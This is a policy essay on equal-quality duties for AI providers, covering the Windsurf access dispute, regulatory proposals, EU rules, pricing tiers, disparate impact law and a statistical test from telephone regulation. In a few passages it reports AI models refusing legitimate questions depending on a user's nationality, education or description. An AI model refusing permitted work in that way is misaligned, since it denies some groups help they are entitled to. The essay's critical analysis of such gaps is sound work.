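The Vanderbilt draft's main evidence is a dispute from 2025. Windsurf, a startup, sold a coding tool built on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the startup's direct access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

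Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Ramzanali and Rajan suspect a third motive, Windsurf's competition with Claude Code. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) goes further and describes a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" against a competitor. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes its own coding agent, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025, Windsurf offered Anthropic's models among more than 20 others, and its default model was based on Claude. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to weaken a rival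 to Claude Code, it would have had as much reason to refuse to supply Cognition.

The motive matters less if the concern is that Anthropic could do this at all. A startup can't easily plan around a supplier that may withdraw on five days' notice because of who might buy the startup. In January 2026 the press reported that Anthropic had also stopped xAI, a rival model provider, from using Claude as a customer of Cursor, another coding tool that Anthropic supplies.

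Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented the Windsurf cut-off, which is likely but not certain. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to belong to OpenAI wasn't similarly situated to its other customers, or that a supplier short of capacity may reasonably favour customers who will stay. Telephone law offers little support for the first argument, since the 1996 Act made incumbents serve newcomers because they were rivals. The second is more plausible, since the draft bars providers from favouring their affiliates when capacity is short but doesn't bar them from favouring long-term customers.

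Windsurf complained about access, but a rule covering only access wouldn't have protected it, because Anthropic could also have driven away Windsurf's users by quietly moving the startup's requests to the back of the queue.

### Neutral Inference

Inference is the work a trained model does each time it answers a request. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), Besanson and Celani, two economists in Buenos Aires, argue that a provider wanting to hold back competitors can slow their requests slightly, make more of them fail or delay new features, and is unlikely to refuse them service or raise its prices. Outsiders can rarely detect this kind of degradation, and the provider can usually blame capacity or safety. It may prefer to keep its rivals weak but in business, because their apps make its model more useful.

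They would regulate a provider only if three conditions hold:

- Other companies' products rely on its service, and switching would require substantial re-engineering and testing, or would make the products measurably worse, costlier or less compliant with the law.
- The provider sells its own products in competition with those companies.
- It can give them worse service without changing its published prices.

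The last two conditions exclude few of the leading providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell apps as well as API access, and any company that runs a model for others can slow some of their requests. So whether the duty binds a leading provider depends mostly on the first condition. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because a customer doesn't have to show that the service is indispensable. But before designating a provider, Besanson and Celani would also look for dependence across many products and for a lasting advantage over close substitutes, so a company that leads for four months and then falls behind might never qualify.

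A designated provider couldn't give its own products materially better speed or reliability than similar outside customers get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. Auditors would test this with repeated measurements against a numerical threshold. The provider would also have to offer similar buyers similar terms, with a quick way to settle disputes.

The remaining obligation, which has no close parallel in telephone regulation, is to keep records of how an assistant chooses outside services. Assistants often make this choice when carrying out a task. If a user asks for a hotel booking, the assistant may pick one booking site out of five. The provider would have to record which sites were eligible, which one the assistant chose and whether a commercial deal influenced the choice. Without such records, a booking site that lost traffic couldn't tell whether it had a worse product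 or had failed to pay.

### How dominant the providers are

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. American competition authorities commonly measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results, and they consider a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. The total for these four companies is a little over 2,800.

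But the leader had recently changed. OpenAI had half of the market at the end of 2023 and lost almost half its share in two years, whereas a local telephone monopoly could expect to keep nearly all its customers for decades.

At least two very large AI assistants compete for the same people. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a person who opens an app once a month counts towards Google's total but may be missing from OpenAI's.

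Some investors and economists conclude that competition makes a duty unnecessary, because a provider that treats its customers badly will lose them when someone releases a better model, which happens often. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that frequent changes of leader may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each company in turn has a few months of power. They argue that this can hurt app makers more than an ordinary monopoly would, because early advantages compound quickly in a fast-moving market. For example, a coding startup that can't use the best model for a few months may lose all its customers.

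The strength of this reply depends on switching costs, which vary widely. Windsurf's users could choose another model from a menu. A company that has tested a medical product on one model for a year, and shown regulators the results, can't switch as easily. Neither proposal measures how long switching takes or what it costs, although Besanson and Celani make these part of their test. Such measurements are the most useful evidence a regulator could collect before deciding which companies to bind.

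Companies can also avoid depending on a developer's service by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a company runs the model on its own computers, the developer can't slow its requests. The developer could still discriminate through the licence that large users of some popular models must sign. Ramzanali opposes any testing regime that would in effect ban open-weight models, partly because they improve competition. As these models improve, the case for his rule weakens, at least for companies with the money and staff to run them.

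Competition helps users less when every provider has the same problem. All six chatbots in the BBC news test did worst in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker who switched between them would have gained little.

### The European Union's gatekeeper rules

The European Union's Digital Markets Act binds only "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers in certain services, such as search engines and app stores. Among other things, it limits how much they can favour their own products. A gatekeeper has six months to comply after the European Commission designates it.

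When the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) appeared in April, seven companies were gatekeepers for 23 services, none of which was an AI assistant. The Commission decided not to amend the law but promised to consider whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the law already contains. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, wanted the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately and to deal with discriminatory API terms.

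The Commission has taken several steps that may help AI assistants reach users and obtain computing power, but none requires an assistant to serve its users equally well. In January 2026 it began specifying how Google must open Android to competing AI services and share search data with rivals. It is also pursuing Meta under ordinary competition law for excluding other companies' assistants from WhatsApp. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that by December the Commission had designated the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers, and that its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, had signalled more investigations into AI.

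A separate law, the Digital Services Act, now covers ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine because of its web search feature, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should look at how the model's design affects the quality and inclusivity of the information people receive. Researchers might then be able to use OpenAI's data to study differences between languages. But finding and reporting such a risk does not commit a company to equal service.

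Vermeulen and Lemoine also think the decision makes a designation under the Digital Markets Act more likely, since that law covers search engines too. That designation would be harder to justify, and it might leave out conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

### Extending a duty to ordinary users

Both American-style proposals protect businesses that buy API access. Suppose a woman pays for an assistant and gets worse answers because of her dialect. Under the Vanderbilt draft, she would first have to show that she was a customer of a foundation model. The draft doesn't define "customer", but it defines an AI application separately from the model it runs on, and she has arguably bought only the application. Congress could solve this by adding a few words to cover people who use a provider's own app.

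Her second, more serious difficulty is that the provider gave her the same model, speed and limits as everyone else on her plan and still served her worse. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating people differently on purpose because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice leaves one group worse off. The draft's list of practices covers things the provider decides, such as speed and model version, but not accuracy or refusals. To help her, a law would have to cover the results people get as well as the terms they are offered.

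A duty would also have to cover people who use the model through another company. If a bank builds its help service on a small, cheap model that works poorly in Yoruba, the provider is responsible for that weakness, but the bank chose the model. A workable law might require the provider to disclose how well each model performs in each language, and hold the bank responsible for choosing one that can't serve its customers.

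Neutral Inference would need a different trigger. Its conditions concern rivals, so a provider that sold no API access would not be bound, even if hundreds of millions of people used its app. The number of users would be a better test, as in the Digital Services Act. That would spare small companies the cost of testing in dozens of languages. It might also exempt the only assistant that works well for a small community, though such a company already has good reason to serve that community well.

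Srinivasan, a law student at Berkeley, has proposed a lighter set of duties to benefit users, called "assistant neutrality". Phone makers would have to let people easily change which assistant a button or spoken command opens, and assistants would have to show the sources of their answers. These duties would make it easier to leave a poor assistant and to check what it says, but they wouldn't require the provider to improve it for those who stay.

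### Whether carrier duties suit AI

In *Common Carriage's Domain* (2018), Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes one of the most systematic cases against extending carrier duties to new technology. He was writing about broadband and cloud computing, but his argument applies easily to AI. He concludes from the history that these duties work best under five conditions: the product is uniform, its connections to other products are simple, the technology is stable and much the same everywhere, the network is already built, and each company's demand is steady. Water, gas and electricity have largely met these conditions.

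AI models meet hardly any of these conditions. They differ in ability, speed and the amount of text they can handle, and providers replace them every few months. Companies are still building data centres on a vast scale, and market shares have shifted sharply. The connection between a model and an app is more complex than text going in and coming out, because it now includes web search, memory and the use of other software. A model provider has at least as many ways to hamper rivals at this connection as AT&T had where rival long-distance companies' networks met its own. Yoo notes that AT&T found countless ways, including making those companies' customers dial extra digits.

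Supporters can answer that they want to compare only customers who buy the same model from the same company. GPT or Claude may change every few months, but on any given day every API customer who orders a particular version buys the same product at a published price. Comparing the service those customers get is much easier than comparing two companies' models, or two networks built with different equipment. This answer works better for complaints about speed and reliability than for complaints that the provider's own app has better features.

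Yoo also argues that equal treatment achieves little without price regulation. Suppose a provider charges its own coding tool and a rival's tool the same very high price for access to its model. The rival may go out of business. The provider's tool makes a loss on paper, but what it pays goes to another part of the same company. The Vanderbilt draft has no limit on prices, so a provider could do this.

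This tactic works less well with quality, because a company that slows its model makes its own users wait too, whereas a high internal price costs the company as a whole nothing.

Yoo also warns that when a few sellers must publish their prices and stick to them, each can see at once if another offers a discount, which makes it easier for them to keep prices high together. The Vanderbilt draft would require sellers to publish every discount in a market where three companies receive 88 percent of the spending. Reporting individual discounts privately to a regulator would reduce this danger.

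Yoo gives supporters one argument, that carrier duties don't depend on monopoly. He notes that the law has often imposed them on taxis, inns and trucking companies, which had plenty of competitors. If he is right, opponents have to show that a duty would do more harm than good, not merely that AI companies compete.

### Free speech

Because an assistant composes its own answers, a duty governing them would raise a First Amendment objection in the United States. The amendment limits the government's power to tell private companies what to say.

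The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. But a majority of the justices wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts is protected expression, and that Texas couldn't interfere with it to create a better balance of views. Some months earlier, Howell (2024) had argued in *Should Internet Platforms Be Classified as Common Carriers?* that platforms exist largely to put some content ahead of other content, and that a strict ban on discrimination would threaten that function. An AI assistant makes even more choices than a platform, since it generates every word of an answer.

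Courts have not settled whether an AI assistant's answers count as anyone's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett suggested that the Constitution might give less protection when a company leaves content moderation decisions to an AI system, because the link to a human choice is weaker. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, that the chatbot's output was speech.

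The objection is weak against rules on speed, outages or access to model versions, which make up most of the Vanderbilt draft. It is stronger against a duty that covers the content of answers. A regulator that required an assistant to be equally willing to discuss two political parties would be interfering with content in much the way Texas did. It is easier to defend a rule that the same factual question must get an equally accurate answer whether it is asked in African American English or Standard American English, because the provider still decides what the answer is. Needless refusals are the hardest case, since a company may sincerely regard its choice of what not to discuss as a statement of its values. A regulator could still leave that choice alone and require only that the assistant apply it to everyone who asks.

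## Which differences in service a duty would allow

Anyone drafting a duty of equal quality has to decide which differences in service are fair. AI providers already treat users differently because of what they pay, how dangerous their requests might be, where they live, how old they are and how much they cost to serve. Any of these can justify a difference in service or be used as an excuse for one. Many other differences have no reason because nobody at the company chose them.

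### Price

The main assistants come in service tiers, which are levels of service that each have their own price. The table shows some of the plans for individuals in late 2026.

| Assistant | Free | About $20 a month | Top plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats | Plus: GPT-6 Sol, within limits, and faster replies | Pro: adds GPT-6 Pro and longer reasoning |
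| Claude | No Fable models | Pro: more use than Free, but Fable models cost extra | Max and Ultra: Fable models for up to half the weekly allowance |
| Gemini | Model chosen automatically | AI Pro: Gemini 4 Neon and 4 times the free allowance | AI Ultra: Gemini 4 Carbon and 20 or 80 times the free allowance |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model of its generation, and Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) adds that it is the smallest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Pro subscribers pay by usage for Fable, the company's most capable generally available model line. Google sells a $4.99 plan with twice the allowance of its free plan.

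A duty to treat similarly situated customers equally would permit most of these differences. A free user and a Plus subscriber have chosen different products, so the free user couldn't demand the subscriber's model. Ramzanali and Rajan expressly allow providers to sell different tiers at different prices "on the open market". Anyone can buy Plus for $20, but a faster plan that OpenAI offered only to customers it favored would probably break the rule.

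The duty would apply within each tier, so two Plus subscribers should get the same models, speed and limits. Companies' current terms allow differences. In May 2026 Google warned that it might limit access because of "testing, experimentation or availability". New models also reach some accounts before others, and OpenAI tells paying customers who can't find GPT-6 that they may not have it yet. A short, random delay seems reasonable because everyone in the tier has the same chance of waiting, but it would be harder to defend if the same customers always got new models last.

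Customers also need to know what they have bought. In *What is the Pro plan*, Anthropic promises Pro subscribers priority access to Claude at busy times, but one of its comparison tables gives that priority only to Max and Ultra subscribers. Until Anthropic resolves the contradiction, nobody can judge whether a Pro subscriber who has to queue has a fair complaint.

A provider can also change how its free and paid tiers differ. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*, free users had limited access to GPT-5.5 Instant, the same everyday model that subscribers used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and moved free users to Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Free users may well have gained, since Luna is a newer model and they can now ask as much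 as they like. But a regulator who counted only messages would have recorded the change as a step towards equality and missed that free users no longer had the same everyday model as subscribers.

### Paid priority and net neutrality

Some plans sell priority over other users. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists priority access at busy times among the benefits, and Google says that if capacity changes, it may restrict users without a Pro or Ultra plan first. When there isn't enough capacity for everyone, serving subscribers first makes other users wait longer. The Magnetic Telegraph Company promised in 1845 not to give customers priority because of their wealth.

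The closest modern precedent is net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without favouring particular websites or apps. The FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them two years later and restored them in 2024. Both versions banned paid prioritisation, in which an internet provider delivers one company's traffic ahead of others' in return for payment or to benefit an affiliated company. But they let providers sell households faster connections at higher prices.

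By that logic, ChatGPT Plus is like a faster home connection, because the person who pays for the better service also receives it. A closer match to paid prioritisation would be a hotel chain paying an assistant's provider to have the assistant check the chain's website first when a user asks for a room. The user would not have asked for this and might not find out.

Businesses that buy API access are harder to classify. A startup that pays for faster replies is a customer of the model provider, like the household, but it also competes with other startups for users, like the video service. Under the FCC's approach, a regulator might forbid the provider from selling it priority. Ramzanali and Rajan compare their proposal to net neutrality, but it allows priority tiers that any startup can buy. A well-funded startup could buy faster replies than a poor one, as long as the provider offered both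 the same price.

The more permissive rule probably suits AI better. A voice app becomes unpleasant to use if it pauses for three seconds, while a program that summarises a company's old contracts can run overnight. If all requests had to wait in the same queue, the voice app would be slower and the company would gain little. A provider could still let its standard service deteriorate so that more people pay to avoid it, a risk that a later section covers.

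The United States no longer has a federal ban on paid prioritisation. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 net neutrality rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under the Communications Act, the FCC can impose common carrier duties only on a "telecommunications service". The court held that broadband is instead an "information service", a category Congress left largely unregulated. Courts had previously deferred to the FCC's reading of the Act, even though that reading changed with the party in power. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Act itself. The groups that had defended the rules chose not to appeal. California's 2018 net neutrality law remains in force.

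The court ruled on what the FCC may do, not on whether paid priority is fair, so supporters of a duty for AI can still use the FCC's reasoning. But they can't easily rely on its authority, because the Act defines an information service partly as a capability for "generating" and "transforming" information, which describes an AI assistant even better than it describes broadband. Congress or a state would have to pass a new law. Ramzanali and Rajan ask Congress for one, but they also cite the FCC's 2024 order as a precedent without mentioning that a court had struck it down a year earlier.

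### Security

A provider may have good reason to keep a powerful model away from most of its customers. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

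OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, works more like a licence. People who do security work can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. OpenAI then relaxes some of the safeguards that would otherwise block their requests.

OpenAI's method fits an equal quality duty more easily than Anthropic's, because anyone who meets OpenAI's conditions can apply, whereas Anthropic picked its partners. A small security company that competes with CrowdStrike might be just as trustworthy, but it would have to compete without the model CrowdStrike has. Anthropic could answer that every extra customer makes theft or misuse more likely, and that it can supervise only a limited number. That argument is strong for the first weeks but weaker after a year. A head start can also be too short to matter much. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced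 that selected organisations would get the model immediately, and ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days.

Telephone companies needed clear and convincing evidence of specific and significant harm to refuse a connection on grounds of network safety. That standard may be too strict for a new AI model, because the best evidence of harm might come from an attack that had already happened. A regulator could instead require the provider to publish its criteria, decide applications within a fixed time and explain refusals. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft exempts measures against malicious or illegal activity. It would make providers publish their policies on refusing service, but it wouldn't set a deadline for decisions or make providers explain their decision to each rejected customer, so they could still easily use security as an excuse to refuse service.

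Such restrictions also affect ordinary users. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking requests can occasionally affect legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 might refuse to tell a student how a well-known computer virus spread, but answer the same question from a vetted professional. The difference is defensible if the student can get vetted too. But a student without an accepted identity document, or in a country where OpenAI can't check one, may have no way to qualify.

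### Place

Google sells its paid AI plans in more than 150 countries and territories, but many features are available in fewer places. The tool that lets Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser works only in the United States and India. Gemini's features in Gmail and Docs support only some languages. In May 2026, neither of the country lists that Google published for its paid plans included Bhutan or Ethiopia, which has more than 120 million people. An Ultra subscriber who travels to an unlisted country can't use Ultra until she leaves.

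An equal quality duty applies where a company sells its product in a country but leaves out part of it. If the company doesn't sell the product there at all, the complaint concerns a duty to serve. For example, if a Canadian and an American pay the same for a Gemini plan, the Canadian gets less because she can't use the Chrome tool. Google could justify this by pointing to a legal obstacle or unfinished tests, or it could charge her less. Wanting to launch first in the most profitable country would be a poor defence under a rule like section 202, which forbids undue preferences for any locality.

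Withholding a feature in some languages can be responsible. The agents that Meta's researchers tested made more mistakes in languages other than English, and sometimes cancelled several meetings instead of one. A company that delays such a tool in Indonesian until it works properly serves Indonesian speakers better than one that releases it in every language at once. Because the delay could become permanent, a regulator could accept it on condition that the company publishes what still needs fixing and a date for its next test.

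National law also limits how much a duty could achieve. An American regulator could require equal service in Alaska and Ohio but would have little reason to protect users in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian government could impose its own duty, but the provider might respond by not offering its assistant there.

### Age and vulnerability

Few people would insist that an assistant treat a 13-year-old exactly like an adult, but companies set different age limits and sometimes change them. In May 2026, Google let people aged 13 and over use Gemini with a paid plan in most countries, though the minimum age was 18 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By November, Google described the plans as available only to adults.

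An age limit is hard to apply because an assistant can't see who is typing. Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and what time of day the person is active. People it classes as under 18 get a more restricted service, and adults it misjudges can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

Restrictions on actual minors are easy to justify, but mistaking adults for minors matters more for an equal quality duty. If the software misjudged adults' ages at the same rate in every group, each group would have the same chance of a small inconvenience. If it often mistook adults with simple vocabularies for children, the restrictions would fall mostly on people who didn't need them. A regulator could require the company to measure its mistakes for each group and correct them quickly.

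The same applies to people at risk. An assistant is right to treat someone who writes about suicide differently by giving them the number of a crisis line. But it would go too far if it then refused for months to tell them the normal dose of a painkiller. Electricity regulators give medically dependent customers extra help during a power cut. Adding help like this needs little justification, but an assistant should withhold help only when there are signs of danger in the conversation, not because it guesses what sort of person is asking. The older Claude model refused more questions from less educated foreigners, which shows how such guesses can lead to condescension.

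### Cost

Customers who cost different amounts to serve are not similarly situated, so a provider can reasonably give them different limits. On 17 May 2026, Google began limiting adults' use of Gemini by the computing each request needs, taking account of the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the conversation. Someone who makes videos now reaches the limit sooner than someone who asks for recipes. This is fairer than allowing both the same number of messages.

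A higher cost can justify only a proportionate difference in service. If serving a language takes 10 percent more computing, that cost doesn't justify giving its speakers a model half as good. The provider should also have to prove the extra cost, because it holds the accounts. The FCC's 2023 broadband rule, described below, took this approach by requiring a company whose practices produced unequal service to show "genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility".

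However, deciding what is feasible takes a lot of judgement. A company with billions in revenue could feasibly make almost any improvement, but almost none would be profitable for a language with few speakers. Comparing languages with similar amounts of text, on the Italian model, would avoid part of this problem.

A limit based strictly on cost can still hurt one group more than another. AI assistants need more computing to handle the same content in some languages than in English, so a limit based on computing would probably let speakers of those languages ask fewer questions. This would happen even though Google applied the same rule to everyone and did not intend to disadvantage anyone.

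### The broadband rule and the Eighth Circuit

American lawyers would call that a possible case of disparate impact, rather than disparate treatment, which is deliberate. A broadband company that refuses to install fast cables in a district because its residents are Black is engaging in disparate treatment. There may be disparate impact if the company installs cables wherever it expects the most revenue and Black districts therefore wait longest.

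The U.S. Congress came close to creating an equal quality duty for broadband in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. Congress told the FCC to make rules to "facilitate equal access", which the Act defines partly as the opportunity to subscribe to service of comparable speed, capacity and delay in a given area. The rules had to prevent discrimination based on income level, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin.

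In November 2023 the FCC voted three to two to ban both disparate treatment and disparate impact, but it never used the rule against anyone. Supporters of banning disparate impact had pointed to cases where intent would be hard to prove. Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity* mentions Hope Village, a mostly Black neighbourhood in Detroit that lost its internet service for 45 days during the pandemic lockdowns. It also cites studies in which large companies charged poor, minority neighbourhoods more for slower service.

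Industry groups sued over the FCC's digital discrimination rules, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. FCC* (2024) called them the first regime ever to forbid practices with a disparate impact based on income. This objection was serious because every price is harder on people with less money, so a company might have to defend ordinary pricing. An AI law with the same wording would make every paid tier legally suspect, including tiers that a rule on similarly situated customers clearly allows.

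On 6 May 2026 the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule. Judge James Loken, writing for a unanimous panel, held that Congress had not authorised liability for disparate impact. According to *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the court compared the 2021 Act with three civil rights laws that do cover disparate impact. The employment and age discrimination laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, which refers to results. The housing law lacks that phrase, but the Supreme Court had found other signs in it, including later amendments, that Congress meant to cover results. The judges found no such language in the 2021 Act's broadband section.

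The FCC argued that Congress's instruction to "prevent" discrimination gave it power over anything that produced unequal access. The court replied that discrimination is an intentional act, so preventing it doesn't include preventing unequal access that nobody intended. The FCC also relied on the word "eliminate", which the court read as referring to future remedies, not fines for past conduct. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not ask the judges to defer to its reading.

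The court also held that the FCC had covered too many companies. The statute addressed broadband providers and their subscribers, while the rule extended to contractors and anyone else who affected access. Because both mistakes were at the core of the rule, the court struck down all of it. The court did not decide whether the FCC could make companies prove that equal service wasn't feasible.

Telecompetitor's *Eighth Circuit knocks out Biden-era digital discrimination FCC rules* reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who had voted against the rule, said it would have forced companies to discriminate by race. He argued that a company liable for unequal results will start treating people according to their group to even out the figures. Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC’s Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026) quotes a press release in which John Bergmayer of the campaign group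 Public Knowledge said that a rule limited to intent "catches almost nothing" and that Congress had meant to address the effects of longstanding practices.

The FCC must still write a new rule, but Carr's commission is unlikely to enforce one vigorously. The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact more widely. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as possible, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on race discrimination in federally funded programmes.

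### What a rule about intent would miss

The ruling interprets one statute, and Congress can still cover unequal results in another, but it would have to do so explicitly. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" but has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect", so a court could well read it as allowing unintended differences in service. Congress would also have to name every kind of company it wanted to bind, including a bank that builds a help service on another company's model.

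Most known gaps between users of AI assistants appear to be unintended. Amazon probably did not intend Rufus to misunderstand questions that omit the word "is". Six chatbots from different companies all did worst on Hindi news, which suggests a shared weakness in their sources rather than hostility to Hindi speakers. A Yoruba speaker may get worse service than an English speaker even with the same model, price and limits. Neither the Yoruba speaker nor the Rufus customer would have a claim under a rule that prohibited only intentional differences.

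Proving that the company knew about the gap might not be enough to show intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that gave veterans, nearly all of them men, first claim on many government jobs. The Supreme Court upheld the law because legislators had not passed it in order to disadvantage women, even though they knew it would. The case was about the Constitution, but it set a demanding standard for intent. An AI company that published its poor scores in Yoruba and did nothing about them could make the same defence.

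The biography experiments are harder to classify. When researchers changed only the description of the user, Claude 3 Opus went from answering a science question to refusing it. Explicitly instructing a program to refuse Russian villagers would clearly be disparate treatment, but Claude had no such instruction, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have wanted that result. A supporter can argue that the company should answer for what its product does with a user's nationality, whatever the cause. An opponent can answer that only a person can have intent. Courts have not settled this question, which would determine whether a rule based on intent covers some of the most troubling evidence.

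A rule on disparate impact can allow some gaps. In American employment law, the complainant must first show that a particular practice harms a group disproportionately. The company can then defend the practice as necessary to its business. It can still lose if the complainant identifies an alternative that would serve the business as well with less harm, and the company refuses to adopt it.

For AI assistants, the result of this test would depend largely on how much it would cost the provider to close each gap. Amazon would have a weak defence for the missing "is" once someone had pointed out the remedy, but a provider whose model struggles in Dzongkha would have a strong one. The outcome for Hindi news would depend on the cost of improving the search system.

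Opponents reasonably worry about scale. A model serves people in hundreds of languages and dialects, and each new version is likely to make it better for some groups and worse for others, so a company might face a complaint after every release. Carr's objection is weaker for AI assistants than for broadband, though. A provider can test its assistant with sample questions in different dialects, as the Rufus researchers did, and improve its answers in the dialects it handles poorly, without finding out any user's race or treating anyone differently because of it.

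A legislature that chose this route would also have to decide which groups to protect. The broadband law's list includes race and national origin but not language, dialect or education. A Yoruba speaker might argue that poor service in her language amounts to discrimination by national origin, but someone whose grammar reflects only a few years of schooling would have no obvious category to claim under. A European Union directive from 2000 bans indirect racial discrimination, the EU's term for a similar idea, in the supply of goods and services, but it doesn't list language either. If language gaps are the main reason for a duty, the legislature should list language in the text.

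## How equal quality is measured

Even a company that treats everyone alike will serve some groups better than others in any given month. One phone company's customers may happen to have the faults that take longest to repair, and speakers of one language may happen to ask an AI assistant harder questions. A regulator enforcing an equal quality duty must decide whether a gap could be due to luck, and then whether a real gap is large enough to matter. American telephone regulators developed a test for this after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and much of it would work for AI assistants.

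### The modified z test

To check whether an incumbent repairs lines as quickly for its rivals' customers as for its own, a regulator takes the difference between the two average repair times and divides it by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. The result is called z:

z = (own average − rivals' average) ÷ (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the standard deviation of repair times for the company's own customers, which measures how widely those times spread around their average. The company made n₁ repairs for its own customers and n₂ for its rivals' customers. A negative z means that the rivals' customers waited longer.

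Suppose the company made 900 repairs for its own customers, which took 24 hours on average with a standard deviation of 12 hours, and 100 repairs for rivals' customers, which took 27 hours on average. The square root of 1/900 + 1/100 is about 0.1054, and multiplying it by 12 gives 1.265 hours. Dividing the difference in averages (24 − 27 = −3 hours) by 1.265 gives a z of about −2.37. If the company treated everyone alike, a result this bad would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred.

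An ordinary z test uses the spread of both groups. The modified version, which New York's regulator adopted first, uses only the spread of the company's own group. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion on Performance Incentives* (2001) explains that erratic service to rivals would widen the spread of their repair times, which would make a real gap look like chance under the ordinary test. If the rivals' repair times in the example had a standard deviation of 40 hours, the ordinary test would give a z of about −0.75, while the modified test would still give −2.37.

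### False alarms and missed violations

The regulator must decide how low z has to be before the company fails. For a given number of repairs, a stricter cut-off catches more violations but also produces more false alarms, in which a company fails although it treated everyone alike.

In California the incumbents wanted a false alarm rate of 5 percent, which means treating any z below about −1.64 as a failure. Their rivals wanted 15 percent. The commission chose 10 percent, or a z of about −1.28, for a trial period. It rejected the argument that 5 percent was the accepted convention, because that convention comes from scientific research. Scientists can often collect more data to be more certain, but a regulator has only the repairs that customers needed that month. The commission also reasoned that it could partly correct for false alarms later by reducing the payments they triggered, whereas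 a missed violation would lead to no action.

The commission's staff estimated that, even with a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the test would on average detect service that was 50 percent worse for a rival's customers only 37 percent of the time. It would detect it 30 percent of the time with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 48 percent with a rate of 20 percent. The commission admitted that there was "no level playing field" if it limited mistakes against incumbents to 10 percent but accepted mistakes against their rivals 40 to 60 percent of the time.

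California created a category of conditional failure for results that passed at a 10 percent cut-off but failed at 20 percent. New York already had such a category, and counted a conditional failure as a failure if it happened in two months out of three. California also told the companies to develop a cut-off that would vary with the number of orders, so that false alarms and missed violations would be equally likely. Staff calculated that if the commission let both error rates rise to 25 percent where data were scarce, the average error rate would be about 7 percent.

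Balancing the two errors requires a threshold for how much worse service must be to count as a violation. The incumbents objected that such thresholds would be very hard to set. The commission pointed out that the incumbents were willing to set nearly identical thresholds to excuse small differences.

### Companies with few customers

If the rival in the example had needed only 10 repairs, with the same averages, z would be about −0.79 and the incumbent would pass even at the 20 percent significance level. If the incumbent really takes three hours longer, on average, to repair this rival's lines, a test at the 10 percent level would detect the difference in about 86 percent of months with 100 repairs each, but in only about 31 percent of months with 10.

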